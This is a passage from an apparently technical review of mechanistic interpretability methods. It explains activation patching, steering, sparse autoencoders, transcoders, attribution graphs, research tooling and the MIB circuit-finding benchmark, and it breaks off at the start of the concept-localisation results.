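The direction of the patch affects which parts a researcher finds. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with an imaginary circuit for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds when both words are present. If the researcher patches activations from random words into the correct phrase, damaging either the head or the neuron destroys the answer, so the experiment finds both. If they start with random words and restore one part at a time, restoring the head does nothing because "Peace" is still missing, so only the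 neuron appears to matter. When a circuit has two interchangeable parts, restoring either one brings the answer back, but damaging only one has no effect.

The result also applies only to the difference between the two sentences. Both need a person's name next, so the patch can't show how GPT-2 predicts a name rather than another kind of word. The result holds only for similar sentences. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names were repeated, GPT-2 gave the wrong name the higher probability 23% of the time, up from 0.7%.

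*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends the logit difference over probabilities, partly because it can reveal parts of the model that work against the right answer. But the logit difference compares only the two names, so a patch could make "Mary" less likely than "John" while the model's actual next word is "the". GPT-2 gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of Wang's sentences, but the right name's average probability was only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on the same task, probably because the right name had to be more likely than every other word, not just the wrong name.

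Patches can also put a model into a state that no real input would produce, and the model may then fail for reasons unrelated to the question being studied. Setting a head's output to zero is the simplest way to remove it, but later layers may rely on that output's usual value. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zeros, so they instead used the head's average output over sentences with three unrelated names. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer activations from a closely matched sentence, which usually disturb the model less. Even then, the patched model has four heads responding to one sentence and the rest to another, a combination that doesn't occur in normal use.

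### Steering by adding a direction

To steer a model, a researcher adds a vector v to the residual stream while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. A common way to get v is to record activations for two contrasting inputs and subtract one from the other. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) shows a one-line command that does this for GPT-2 with InterpKit, a small open program by Davide Zani. The command subtracts the activation for "earth" from the one for "aquatic", adds the result in a later layer with α = 2, and has the model continue "My favorite animal is the". The user then compares this continuation with the model's normal one.

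If the steered model names more sea animals, the direction influences which animal it names, but the model may not normally use that direction to choose. Adding any large enough vector will change the text, so it is useful to compare the result with the effect of a random vector of the same length. Lin and Chanin found it easy to steer small models too strongly, and had to limit the changes to fewer layers to get the intended result.

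Researchers can also swap one lens direction for another, which is a sharper test of the hidden words that the Jacobian lens finds. To complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", the model may need to represent France, which is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped such intermediate ideas, the answers changed too. The reviewer considered a simpler explanation, that the direction for "France" resembles the one for "Paris", so swapping it changes the answer directly. But in the middle layers, swapping the country worked much better than swapping the answer, which would be unexpected if the simpler explanation were right. The reviewer's team also tried Qwen 3.6 27B, and on some prompts the two swaps worked about equally well, so the evidence is weaker for that model.

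### Software for research

Developers write their models' code differently and give the same part different names. TransformerLens, which Neel Nanda started and volunteers now maintain, solves this by rewriting many models in one common form, so an experiment written for GPT-2 needs few changes to run on another model. Wang and colleagues used a version of TransformerLens's predecessor.

A rewritten model may not match the original. A small error in how the code handles word positions or rescaling changes every later activation, often without making the text obviously worse. TransformerLens also merges some of the model's constants into neighbouring weights by default. This changes the activations but not the predictions, so a probe or steering vector made with the original code may not work. Researchers can run the same text through both versions and compare the logits, then the activations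 they plan to use. *Silent Dissent* (2026) checked its own code for the Jacobian lens this way, and it matched the original to one part in a hundred million. The paper also fitted a new lens for Gemma, because the ready-made one came from the base model and the paper studied the version trained as an assistant.

nnsight, from David Bau's group at Northeastern University, avoids rewriting by attaching to the model's existing code. This allows other tools to support more models. Anthropic's circuit-tracer, for example, worked with only a few selected models until it gained support for nnsight, as Neuronpedia reported in January 2026. The same group leads the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service with public funding that runs large open models on shared computers. A researcher writes an experiment on a laptop, nnsight sends it to the service, and only the requested results come back. This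 gives small laboratories access to the activations of models they couldn't run themselves, though only for the models that the service offers.

pyvene, from Stanford, treats the change to a model as something that people can save and share. A researcher specifies which activation to change and how, and others can load the same specification. It can also train a change, for instance to find the direction whose replacement best switches an answer.

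### Why fast servers hide activations

Programs such as vLLM serve many users quickly, partly by discarding the intermediate results that researchers need.

Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* why hooks conflict with fast servers. A fast server records a fixed sequence of operations and has the graphics processor replay it. An ordinary hook interrupts the replay to run its own code, forcing the server onto a slower path. Servers also combine several operations into one. Fast attention routines, for example, never store the full table showing how strongly each token draws on each earlier one, so a hook can't copy it. If a hook makes the server store a result that it would normally keep in higher precision, the rounding can change the model's output. On Qwen3-0.6B, most hook positions left the output identical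 to the last bit, but hooks on two inputs to attention changed it slightly in 16-bit mode.

The servers' code can also be confusing. For example, vLLM keeps the residual stream in two pieces, so *VERS* (2026) had to apply its steering to their sum. A hook that read only one piece would record only part of the vector.

Neuronpedia, an open platform for interpretability, released interp-engine in August 2026 to combine vLLM's speed with research access. It can read and change activations at 34 standard points in models from GPT-2 to Gemma 4. Lin (2026) reports in *Introducing: interp-engine* that it has more than 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face's standard code on the large model DeepSeek V4 Flash, though this is the developers' own figure. The developers also compared its outputs for more than 50 models with those of other tools, and found errors in some of those tools. They published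 the comparison scripts, so researchers can repeat the check for the model they use.

IBM's vLLM Hook is for people who already run a model on vLLM. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) divides its uses into passive ones, which save activations without affecting the answer, and active ones, which change the activations. The user lists the relevant layers or heads in a file. One example for IBM's Granite 3.1 8B lists 41 attention heads whose behaviour may reveal hidden instructions in a document.

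IBM's *A new way of debugging open-weight models* describes a hypothetical bank whose model names a rival's product 1% of the time, and says the tool can find exactly which connections seem responsible and apply a fix. But according to Ko and colleagues, working out which activations matter is outside the project's scope. The bank would have to do that first with research tools, and then check that the fix didn't harm the other 99% of answers.

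### Memory and cost at the largest sizes

Recorded activations take up far more space than the text that produced them. The residual stream of the smallest Llama 2 takes 32 layers × 4,096 numbers per layer × 2 bytes per number, or about 262 kilobytes per token. A million tokens of text, which fill only a few megabytes, produce 262 gigabytes of activations, about 20 times the size of the model's weights. Saving only one layer reduces this to 8 gigabytes. Attention tables grow even faster, because doubling the length of a prompt quadruples their size.

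All this data has to leave the graphics processor through a connection of limited speed. Yu and colleagues' open tool, DMI-Lib, copies activations to a separate area of memory and sends them on while the model keeps running. They measured a slowdown of 0.4% to 6.8% when processing text in bulk and about 6% on average in a moderately busy online service. If the data arrives faster than the connection can carry it, the user must either make the model wait or drop some recordings.

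With enough engineering, researchers can record activations from even the largest open models. *Interpretability infra at frontier scale*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes how the company added recording to a fast inference server and collected activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, in a single overnight run. Fitting a Jacobian lens is harder, because the software must also work backwards through the layers to calculate the rates of change, which takes more memory than running the model. By July 2026, Neuronpedia offered ready-made lenses for 36 models, the largest being Llama 70B, and was asking volunteers to contribute lenses for larger ones.

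## Breaking a model's activity into features and circuits

Wang and colleagues found out what information GPT-2's attention heads carry by guessing and then testing each guess on a different kind of sentence. Since 2023, researchers have built tools that require less guessing. These tools split activations into features, label the features, and trace how earlier features lead to later ones and then to the model's answer.

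### Why single neurons are hard to read

A feed-forward network computes many intermediate numbers, called neurons, and combines them into the vector it adds to the residual stream. A few neurons come close to representing one idea, such as the units that tracked quotation marks, but most respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to study. Lin and colleagues show one such neuron from a model that OpenAI trained on Python code. Its values are highest on the keyword `for` and most negative on the function `sorted`.

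The usual explanation is superposition. According to Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. A space with 768 dimensions has at most 768 directions at right angles to each other, but far more that are nearly at right angles. As long as only a few concepts are active at once, the small overlaps cause little interference. The useful unit of analysis is therefore a direction across many neurons, and the problem is to find those directions.

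### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on a model's saved activations. Its encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list z, with one number for each feature. Its decoder tries to rebuild h from that list:

z = ReLU(W h + c)

ĥ = b + D z

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and together the columns form the dictionary. Training adjusts W, c, b and D to make this sum as small as possible:

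‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

The first part is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use thousands of features for every token, which would make the result hard to interpret. The number λ sets how much error to accept in exchange for fewer active features. Developers usually keep each column of D at length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by making D larger and z smaller.

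Suppose an activation has only two numbers and the dictionary has three features: "French" with the direction (1, 0), "question" with (0, 1), and "French question" with (0.71, 0.71). On a French question, the model produces (2, 2). The autoencoder can rebuild this in two ways:

| Features used | Reconstruction | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| "French" at 2 and "question" at 2 | 2 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) = (2, 2) | 4λ |
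| "French question" at 2.83 | 2.83 × (0.71, 0.71) = (2, 2) | 2.83λ |

Both are exact apart from rounding, so the choice depends on the penalty, which is lower for the single feature. But later parts of the model may use the two ideas separately, some using the language and others the fact that the text is a question. In that case the dictionary has merged two concepts that the model keeps separate. Someone who relied on the "French" feature to detect French text would also miss this sentence, because that feature is at zero.

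*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a similar fault called absorption, in which a specialised feature takes over part of a broader one. The opposite fault is splitting, in which one concept is spread over several features. In either case, an inactive feature doesn't prove that the information is absent.

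The penalty also makes feature values too small. With λ = 0.2, reducing "French question" from 2.83 to 2.73 raises the error by 0.01 but lowers the penalty by 0.02, so training settles on the smaller value. Newer designs avoid this shrinkage. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, sets values below it to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A top-k autoencoder has no penalty and keeps only the k largest values for each token.

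The choice of k strongly affects how many features a top-k autoencoder recovers. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a test on artificial data made from 128 known features, in which the autoencoder recovered 98.4% of them with k = 20 but only 23.4% with k = 50. Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so developers can't tune k this way. David Chanin's SynthSAEBench provides about 16,000 artificial features for comparing designs, but a design that works on those may do badly on a real model.

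### Labelling the features

The columns of D are unlabeled. To label a feature, a researcher collects the passages where its value is highest and looks for what they have in common. This takes a few minutes, which is too slow for a dictionary of a hundred thousand features.

In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 write such descriptions for the neurons of GPT-2. GPT-4 then used each description to predict the neuron's value on every token of new passages, and the description was scored by how well the predictions matched the real values. This takes a lot of computation, and in 2024 EleutherAI's Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues published an open version with tests that need less. In one test, a judge model reads the description and a mixed set of passages, then picks the passages it predicts will activate the feature. If five of ten passages activate the feature, and the judge picks four of those and one other,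 it has sorted eight of the ten correctly.

The result depends heavily on the other passages. If those passages were all recipes, the description "text about sport" would pass easily, even for a feature that responds only to basketball. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore recommend using passages that nearly fit the description and checking that the description doesn't fit other features equally well.

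A labelling program also needs to suit the model. Neuronpedia's usual program produced useless labels for OpenAI's Python model, such as "snippets of code". A version written for Python gave more specific ones, such as "for loop and its iterable". Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable.

### Shared dictionaries and Neuronpedia

Training these dictionaries is expensive, so most researchers use published ones. In a joint report by Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues estimate that storing the activations for a billion tokens from every layer of a small Llama model takes more than 130 terabytes. Most groups instead store activations for about a million tokens at a time and replace them during training.

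Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope covers the Gemma 2 models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor for Gemma 3, which the company released in December 2025. The successor has autoencoders for every layer of five models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The dictionaries come in several sizes, and *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends those with about 262,000 features, of which 30 to 60 are active on a typical token. DeepMind trained them with a version of the Matryoshka method, which requires the first part of the dictionary to rebuild the activation by itself. In the example above, if "French" and "question" came first, they would have to rebuild (2, 2) without the merged feature, so they would stay active on French questions.

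OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai, made Llama Scope, a set of dictionaries for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and later made another set for a version of that model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Goodfire covered a larger Llama, but only at one layer. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* (2025) reports that its dictionaries use 121 features per token at layer 50 of the 70B model and 91 at layer 19 of the 8B one, but gives neither their total size nor the training cost. Goodfire tested the features mainly by steering the model with them, making it talk like a pirate or sound anxious, and had Claude grade the answers. Like any steering test, this doesn't show whether the model normally uses those features.

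Neuronpedia hosts all these collections, as well as EleutherAI's top-k autoencoders for Llama. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started the site in 2023 to display OpenAI's data on GPT-2's neurons. In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, Lin (2025) recalls that the site was briefly a game in which visitors competed to write the best descriptions of neurons. Players submitted more than 10,000 descriptions, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's.

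Lin released the site's code on 31 March 2025, along with 4 terabytes of data on 11 models. The data included more than 60 million features and 50 million descriptions. Anyone can now run a private copy with their own model and dictionaries.

Suppose a Gemma model keeps misreading a date in a contract. The person checking it can paste the sentence into the site and see which features are active on each token. If a feature for American dates is active on a British date, they can open its page, read the passages that activate it most, and try their own sentences to see whether the label fits. They can then reduce the feature's activation and check whether the answer changes. This takes a few minutes and no hardware of their own, but only if somebody has trained a dictionary for that model and layer.

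Volunteers fill some of the gaps. David Chanin has made dictionaries for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Ai2's Olmo 3 7B, and Bartosz Cywinski has made one for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo. The Olmo dictionaries are particularly useful because Ai2 has published the training data, so researchers can search it for text that might have produced a feature.

### Transcoders and the replacement model

An autoencoder breaks down the activations at one point in the model into features. To explain an answer, researchers also need to know how features in one layer produce features in the next, and the feed-forward networks make this difficult. Each network adds up its inputs and then applies a nonlinear function, so the effect of one feature depends on which others are active.

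A transcoder imitates a model's feed-forward network by predicting the network's output from its input, using only a few active features at a time. Researchers can study these features instead of the original neurons. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), Jacob Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They found the features at least as interpretable as those of sparse autoencoders.

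Anthropic's cross-layer transcoder lets a feature write to its own layer and all later ones. If x is the residual stream, a the feature values and ŷ the predicted output of a feed-forward network, then in layer ℓ

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D₁→ℓ a₁ + D₂→ℓ a₂ + … + Dℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

With a cross-layer transcoder, an idea that persists through ten layers can be one feature instead of ten copies, which makes the circuit much shorter. But each feature needs a separate set of output numbers for every layer it writes to. In the joint report's tests on GPT-2 small, ordinary transcoders had 131,072 features per layer. Each feature reads 768 numbers and writes 768, so the 12 layers needed about 2.4 billion parameters, almost 20 times as many as GPT-2 small itself. For about the same number of parameters, the cross-layer version could have only 32,768 features per layer. It still gave slightly better results.

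Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features for a small 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They then built a replacement model by swapping every feed-forward network for the transcoder's predictions. The largest version for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on half the test prompts. The test excluded the easiest prompts, using only those where the original was right but less than 80% confident.

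A copy that is wrong half the time can't explain much about the original model, so the researchers correct it for each prompt they study. They run the original model, save its attention patterns and rescaling factors, and use these fixed values in the copy. They also measure the transcoder's error at each layer and token and add it back. The corrected copy, called a local replacement model, gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. But the corrections produce this match, and the copy may still reach the answer differently.

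### Reading an attribution graph

With these values fixed, the effects of features on one another simply add up. Researchers can draw them as an attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible next tokens. The edge from feature s to feature t is the activation of s multiplied by the weight between them:

A = a_s × w

Suppose a feature gets 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 from one earlier feature, 2.5 × 0.6 = 1.5 from another, and −0.3 from a third. Its total input is 3.0, and if that is above its threshold, the feature is active at 3.0. The graph shows how much each earlier feature contributed to that total.

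Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. A pruning program keeps the nodes and edges that most influence the output. This typically removes nine nodes in ten and loses about 20% of the explanation. Researchers then group similar features by hand.

In one of Anthropic's examples, the 18-layer model has to complete "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and correctly adds "DAG". The graph runs from the words to the answer in four steps:

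1. Some features are active on "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Three of them respond to "digital" in different spellings and contexts, and the researchers treat these as one group because they all have the same role here.
2. At the end of the prompt, other features promote the first letter of each word in its correct position.
3. The features for D and A feed features that promote "DA" followed by another letter, and these lead to features for "DAG".
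4. The "DAG" features raise the score of that token, helped by features for being inside an acronym and for an acronym that already starts with N.

The researchers checked this by reversing the sign of the "Digital" features in the original model. The features for the word's first letter and for "DA" both became weaker, as the graph predicts.

In the graph, the word "National" has very little influence on the answer, although the model has to detect that its N is already there. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects where the attention heads look. The graph can't show this effect because the method holds attention patterns fixed.

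### Circuit tracing outside Anthropic

Anthropic published the method in March 2025, but nobody outside the company could try it on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Two months later, Anthropic released *circuit-tracer*, a library that builds and displays these graphs for open-weight models and lets users change features to test an explanation. Anthropic credits the work to Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, who were in its fellowship programme. The first version covered a small Llama model and Gemma 2 2B, for which it used transcoders that Google DeepMind had already trained for Gemma Scope.

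EleutherAI and Goodfire soon repeated the work with their own software. EleutherAI released a library called Attribute, and Goodfire built a version for GPT-2. Lindsey and colleagues report that these replications reproduced many of the original findings. When Gemma 2 2B completes "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", features for Texas become active first, followed by features that promote "Austin". The graph also shows shortcuts from Dallas to Austin, so the model is partly working through the state and partly recalling a direct association. This could matter for reliability because a shortcut may fail on a less famous city.

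Goodfire studied how GPT-2 continues "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the next number should be above 11. One feature is active only when the first year ends in a number close to 11, and it favours larger numbers. Others favour large numbers regardless of the year, which is often wrong but better than chance. Another favours even numbers after odd ones, which has no obvious use here. An earlier study by Hanna and colleagues gave a somewhat different account of the same behaviour. According to the joint report, the transcoders' preference for narrow features may be one reason for the difference.

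The joint report also tested whether more accurate transcoders give better graphs. It measured graph quality with a replacement score, the share of influence on the answer that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to errors. Among transcoders of the same design, those that imitated the feed-forward networks more accurately generally scored higher. Extra training made one GPT-2 replacement model's predictions much closer to the original's, but its score fell from 0.723 to 0.705. In many graphs, the errors were so large that researchers couldn't trace the important steps.

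The joint report mentions a proposed way to include attention, but nobody had yet reproduced it on an open model. OpenMOSS already had a tool that could include attention. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) describes this tool, which replaces a layer's attention heads with a much larger number of simple ones. Each writes in a single direction, and only a few are active on each token. In February 2026, OpenMOSS combined these heads with transcoders, so that features replace both the attention and the feed-forward networks. Two months later, Neuronpedia added the method for Qwen3 1.7B. Its graphs include pairs of features that explain why a token draws on an earlier one, the kind of information missing for "National". Researchers still have to show that these explanations hold for the original model.

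Meta researchers also trained top-k transcoders for their own study, and one of them, Zheng Zhao, worked with Hanna to add support for these transcoders to circuit-tracer. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses circuit-tracer to study what changes when developers train a model to reason. It traces why such a model wrote "Wait" in the middle of a mathematics problem. The features that contributed most were added by the extra training and promote words that signal a change of approach.

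### Training a model with fewer connections

Researchers use dictionaries and transcoders to try to understand a model after training. In 2025, OpenAI instead trained a small model to be easier to understand from the start. During training, it forced about 99% of the weights to zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. The model wrote only Python code and was much weaker than an ordinary model of its size, but people could follow the circuits for some of its behaviours. OpenAI released the model, and Neuronpedia built a viewer for it.

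Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, used that model to test whether individual weights have a clear purpose. They set one weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change most. A language model reads those places and writes short Python functions that try to predict where the weight matters. The researchers then remove the weight everywhere except where a function is true, and measure how much of the damage disappears:

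recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight partly restored − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

For one weight, the function was true on the words `import` and `from`. Keeping the weight only on those words prevented all the damage, and keeping it everywhere else prevented none. To pass, a function has to recover at least 75% of the loss, while its opposite recovers no more than 25%. It also has to be true on at most half the text, because a function that was always true would recover all the loss without explaining anything about the weight.

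The researchers compared OpenAI's model with three others. Two came from a researcher named Drori, who had trained a sparse and an ordinary model on simple stories. The third was EleutherAI's Pythia-70m. The figures are the percentages of sampled non-zero weights that passed:

| Model | On the text used to write the function | Reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 37.3 | 15.0 |
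| Drori, sparse | 21.4 | 9.6 |
| Drori, ordinary | 13.2 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, ordinary | 12.0 | 0.4 |

Among the weights with the largest effect, the share was up to 20–30% in the sparse models and 0–3% in the ordinary ones. This is the study's most striking comparison, but the sample included few such weights from Drori's ordinary model and none from Pythia, so the table is better evidence. It gives the same ranking. Changing the labelling model moved the percentages by up to about 30 points.

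Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that most parameters in the sparse models have an explanation, but that includes the 99% that are zero and do nothing. The labels for the rest show when a weight matters, not what it does. Most of these labels depend on one to three neighbouring tokens. The researchers had to use a substitute for OpenAI's training text because the company had not released it.

### Describing an activation in a sentence

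A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in ordinary English instead of as a list of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) introduced the method. One language model, the verbalizer, writes a description of the activation. A second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone.

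Both start as copies of the model under study. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that training was unstable when it began directly from these copies, so the developers first train both on activations paired with Claude's summaries of the preceding text. After that, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the reward as

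r = −2(1 − cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the original activation and the rebuilt one. A perfect match earns 0, and a cosine of 0.9 earns −0.2.

This reward doesn't depend on whether the description is true, so a false description can score as well as a true one if the reconstructor has learned which activation it goes with. The descriptions may still contain useful information. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) repeated Anthropic's method on Qwen3-8B and tested it on hidden facts about texts, such as the native language of someone writing in English. Qwen was usually better at naming these facts from a few descriptions of its own activations than from the text.

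Neuronpedia has hosted these autoencoders since May 2026, so people can try them without training their own. Their sentences are easier to read than a list of features, but it is harder to tell which parts come from the activation and which are the verbalizer's guesses.

### Where the ideas came from

The mathematics behind sparse autoencoders is older than language models. Barez and colleagues trace it to research on sparse coding in the 1990s, and Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a 2018 study that used it on sentences. In 2023, two groups applied it to transformers at about the same time. At Anthropic, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues studied a one-layer model in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). Hoagy Cunningham led the other group, which was outside the large companies. By 2025 he had co-written Anthropic's paper on circuit tracing.

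The central step in circuit tracing also came from outside Anthropic. Ameisen and colleagues say they build their graphs in essentially the same way as Dunefsky's group, and OpenMOSS was publishing circuits made of features in early 2024. Anthropic's main additions were the cross-layer design, the corrections for each prompt, and the scale. Its method did not explain attention, and the later work that did came partly from Fudan.

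Automatic labelling and weight-sparse training began at OpenAI. EleutherAI made labelling affordable. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim ran a test on the sparse model that its developers had not. Slava Chalnev invented natural language autoencoders independently of Anthropic.

The community has contributed several of the original ideas and most of the outside checks, but it relies on companies for resources. The first Gemma graphs needed Google DeepMind's transcoders, and Anthropic is one of Neuronpedia's funders. The replications cover only small open models, where Lindsey and colleagues found the mechanisms less interesting than in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Outsiders can't reproduce the Haiku graphs because Anthropic has not released that model's weights.

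## Testing whether an explanation of a model is correct

Suppose a Gemma model misreads a British date while a feature labelled "American dates" is active. The label is weak evidence that the feature explains the mistake. Labels usually come from the passages where a feature is most active, and this feature may also respond, less strongly, to prices or version numbers that nobody looked at. Even an accurate label doesn't show that the model uses the feature to read dates. A circuit diagram has a similar weakness, because a person chose which features to group and what to call each group.

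Changing the model is a better test, but it can mislead too. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case that Makelov and colleagues published in 2024, in which a patch changed the answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for American dates and −1 for British ones, but no later layer reads it. The second controls the answer, but it is 0 on all normal text. A researcher takes an American date, (1, 0), and replaces only the part of it that lies along the diagonal direction d = (1/√2, 1/√2), using the value from a British date, (−1, 0). The result is

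(1, 0) + [(−2, 0) · d] d = (1, 0) + (−1, −1) = (0, −1).

The second number was 0 for both dates but is now −1, so the answer changes. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the model reads dates through this direction.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Research groups used to test each new method on tasks and measures they chose themselves, which made it hard to tell whether methods were improving. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a shared test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. One of its two tracks tests methods for finding circuits, and the other tests methods for finding where a model stores a particular concept. The team came mostly from universities, including Boston University, Northeastern and the Technion.

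Both tracks use four tasks and four open-weight models: GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. These are the combinations in the circuit track:

| Task | Example | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a name | The sentence about John and Mary | All four |
| Arithmetic | The sum of 13 and 25 | Llama |
| Multiple choice | The colour of a box that the prompt has just called brown | Qwen, Gemma, Llama |
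| ARC science questions | School science with four options | Gemma and Llama (easy part), Llama (harder part) |

Testing other combinations of model and task would reveal little, because a model that can't do a task has no working mechanism to find. GPT-2 small, for example, answers only 6% of the multiple-choice questions correctly.

Each item comes with a fixed counterfactual input, because a patch explains only the difference between its two inputs. If the counterfactual swaps the two names, the circuit has to distinguish John from Mary. If it brings in a random name, the circuit only has to distinguish a name in the sentence from one outside it. With fixed pairs, researchers can't pick the comparison that suits their method. They can develop a method on public data, but for the official score they upload their circuits, and the benchmark's software runs them on a private test set. For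 the name task, this set uses names and objects that don't occur in the public data.

### Scoring a circuit

A circuit here is a set of connections between parts of the model. To test one, the software runs the model on the original input but gives everything outside the circuit its activations from the counterfactual. If the circuit does most of the work, the answer should hardly change. The score for this is called faithfulness:

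f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit of the original input's right answer minus the logit of the counterfactual input's right answer. N is the full model, C is the model with only the circuit left intact, and ∅ is the model with everything replaced. In Wang and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, m was 3.55 for the full model and should be about −3.55 with everything replaced. A circuit with an m of 2.13 would have a faithfulness of (2.13 + 3.55)/7.10 = 0.8.

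Larger circuits usually score higher, so a single score depends on where the researcher stopped adding connections. Mueller and colleagues therefore test circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and measure two areas. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, the full model's value. Suppose a method gives these results at four sizes:

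| Share of connections | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |

The area of each strip is its width times the average of its two heights:

CPR = 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.84

CMD = 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.06

In this example the two areas add up to 0.9, the width of the range, so they carry the same information. This stops being true once faithfulness goes above 1, which happens when a circuit leaves out parts of the model that work against the right answer. If the four values were 0.6, 1, 1.4 and 1, CPR would rise to 1.04, which looks better, but CMD would rise to 0.18, which is worse. Researchers can use CPR to find which parts help the model, but they need CMD to find out what the model actually does, including its mistakes.

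Both areas give little weight to small circuits, which people have the best chance of understanding. Circuits with up to 10% of the connections cover only a tenth of the range, so a method can score well even if its small circuits fail.

### Which methods find circuits

Patching one connection at a time and rerunning the model measures each connection's importance exactly, but this is too slow for large models. Attribution patching estimates all the effects in a few runs by multiplying the change in each activation by the rate at which the logit difference responds to that activation. A more accurate version uses integrated gradients, averaging that rate over several points between the two inputs. Mask optimisation instead trains a number for each connection, turning off as many connections as possible while keeping the model's behaviour.

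The table shows some of Mueller and colleagues' results. The first three columns of figures are CMD, where 0 is best:

| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen, names | Llama, harder science | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| With integrated gradients, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
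| With integrated gradients, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Mask optimisation | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | 0.74 |
| Information flow, no patching | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

Attribution and mask optimisation methods do best, and integrated gradients on the inputs has the best average across tasks. These methods are close to perfect on the name task, which researchers have studied for years. They do much worse on the harder science questions, which are closer to what people ask a model in practice.

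The last column comes from a fifth model, which Mueller and colleagues trained to do the name task with a circuit they had chosen in advance. They borrowed the idea from an earlier benchmark, InterpBench. Because they know which connections are in the circuit, they can measure how often a method ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

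Exact patching had the best CMD on GPT-2 but scored only 0.28 on the known circuit, so it tended to rank the real connections below the others. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples, and that patching one connection at a time misses combined effects. The information-flow method did badly on GPT-2 and Qwen but matched the overall winner on the known circuit. The known circuit comes from only one small artificial model, but these results show that a circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour well without containing the connections the model really uses.

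### Which methods find concepts

In the second track, researchers start with a hypothesis about the steps a model follows, for example that a model adding 17 and 25 stores whether to carry a one. They submit the location in the model where they think it stores this, and the software replaces the activation there with the one from 30 + 47, which has no carry. Under the hypothesis, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of replacements after which the model gives the predicted answer. This track also includes RAVEL, an older test about the country, continent and language of cities.

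These are averages over all the layers tested:

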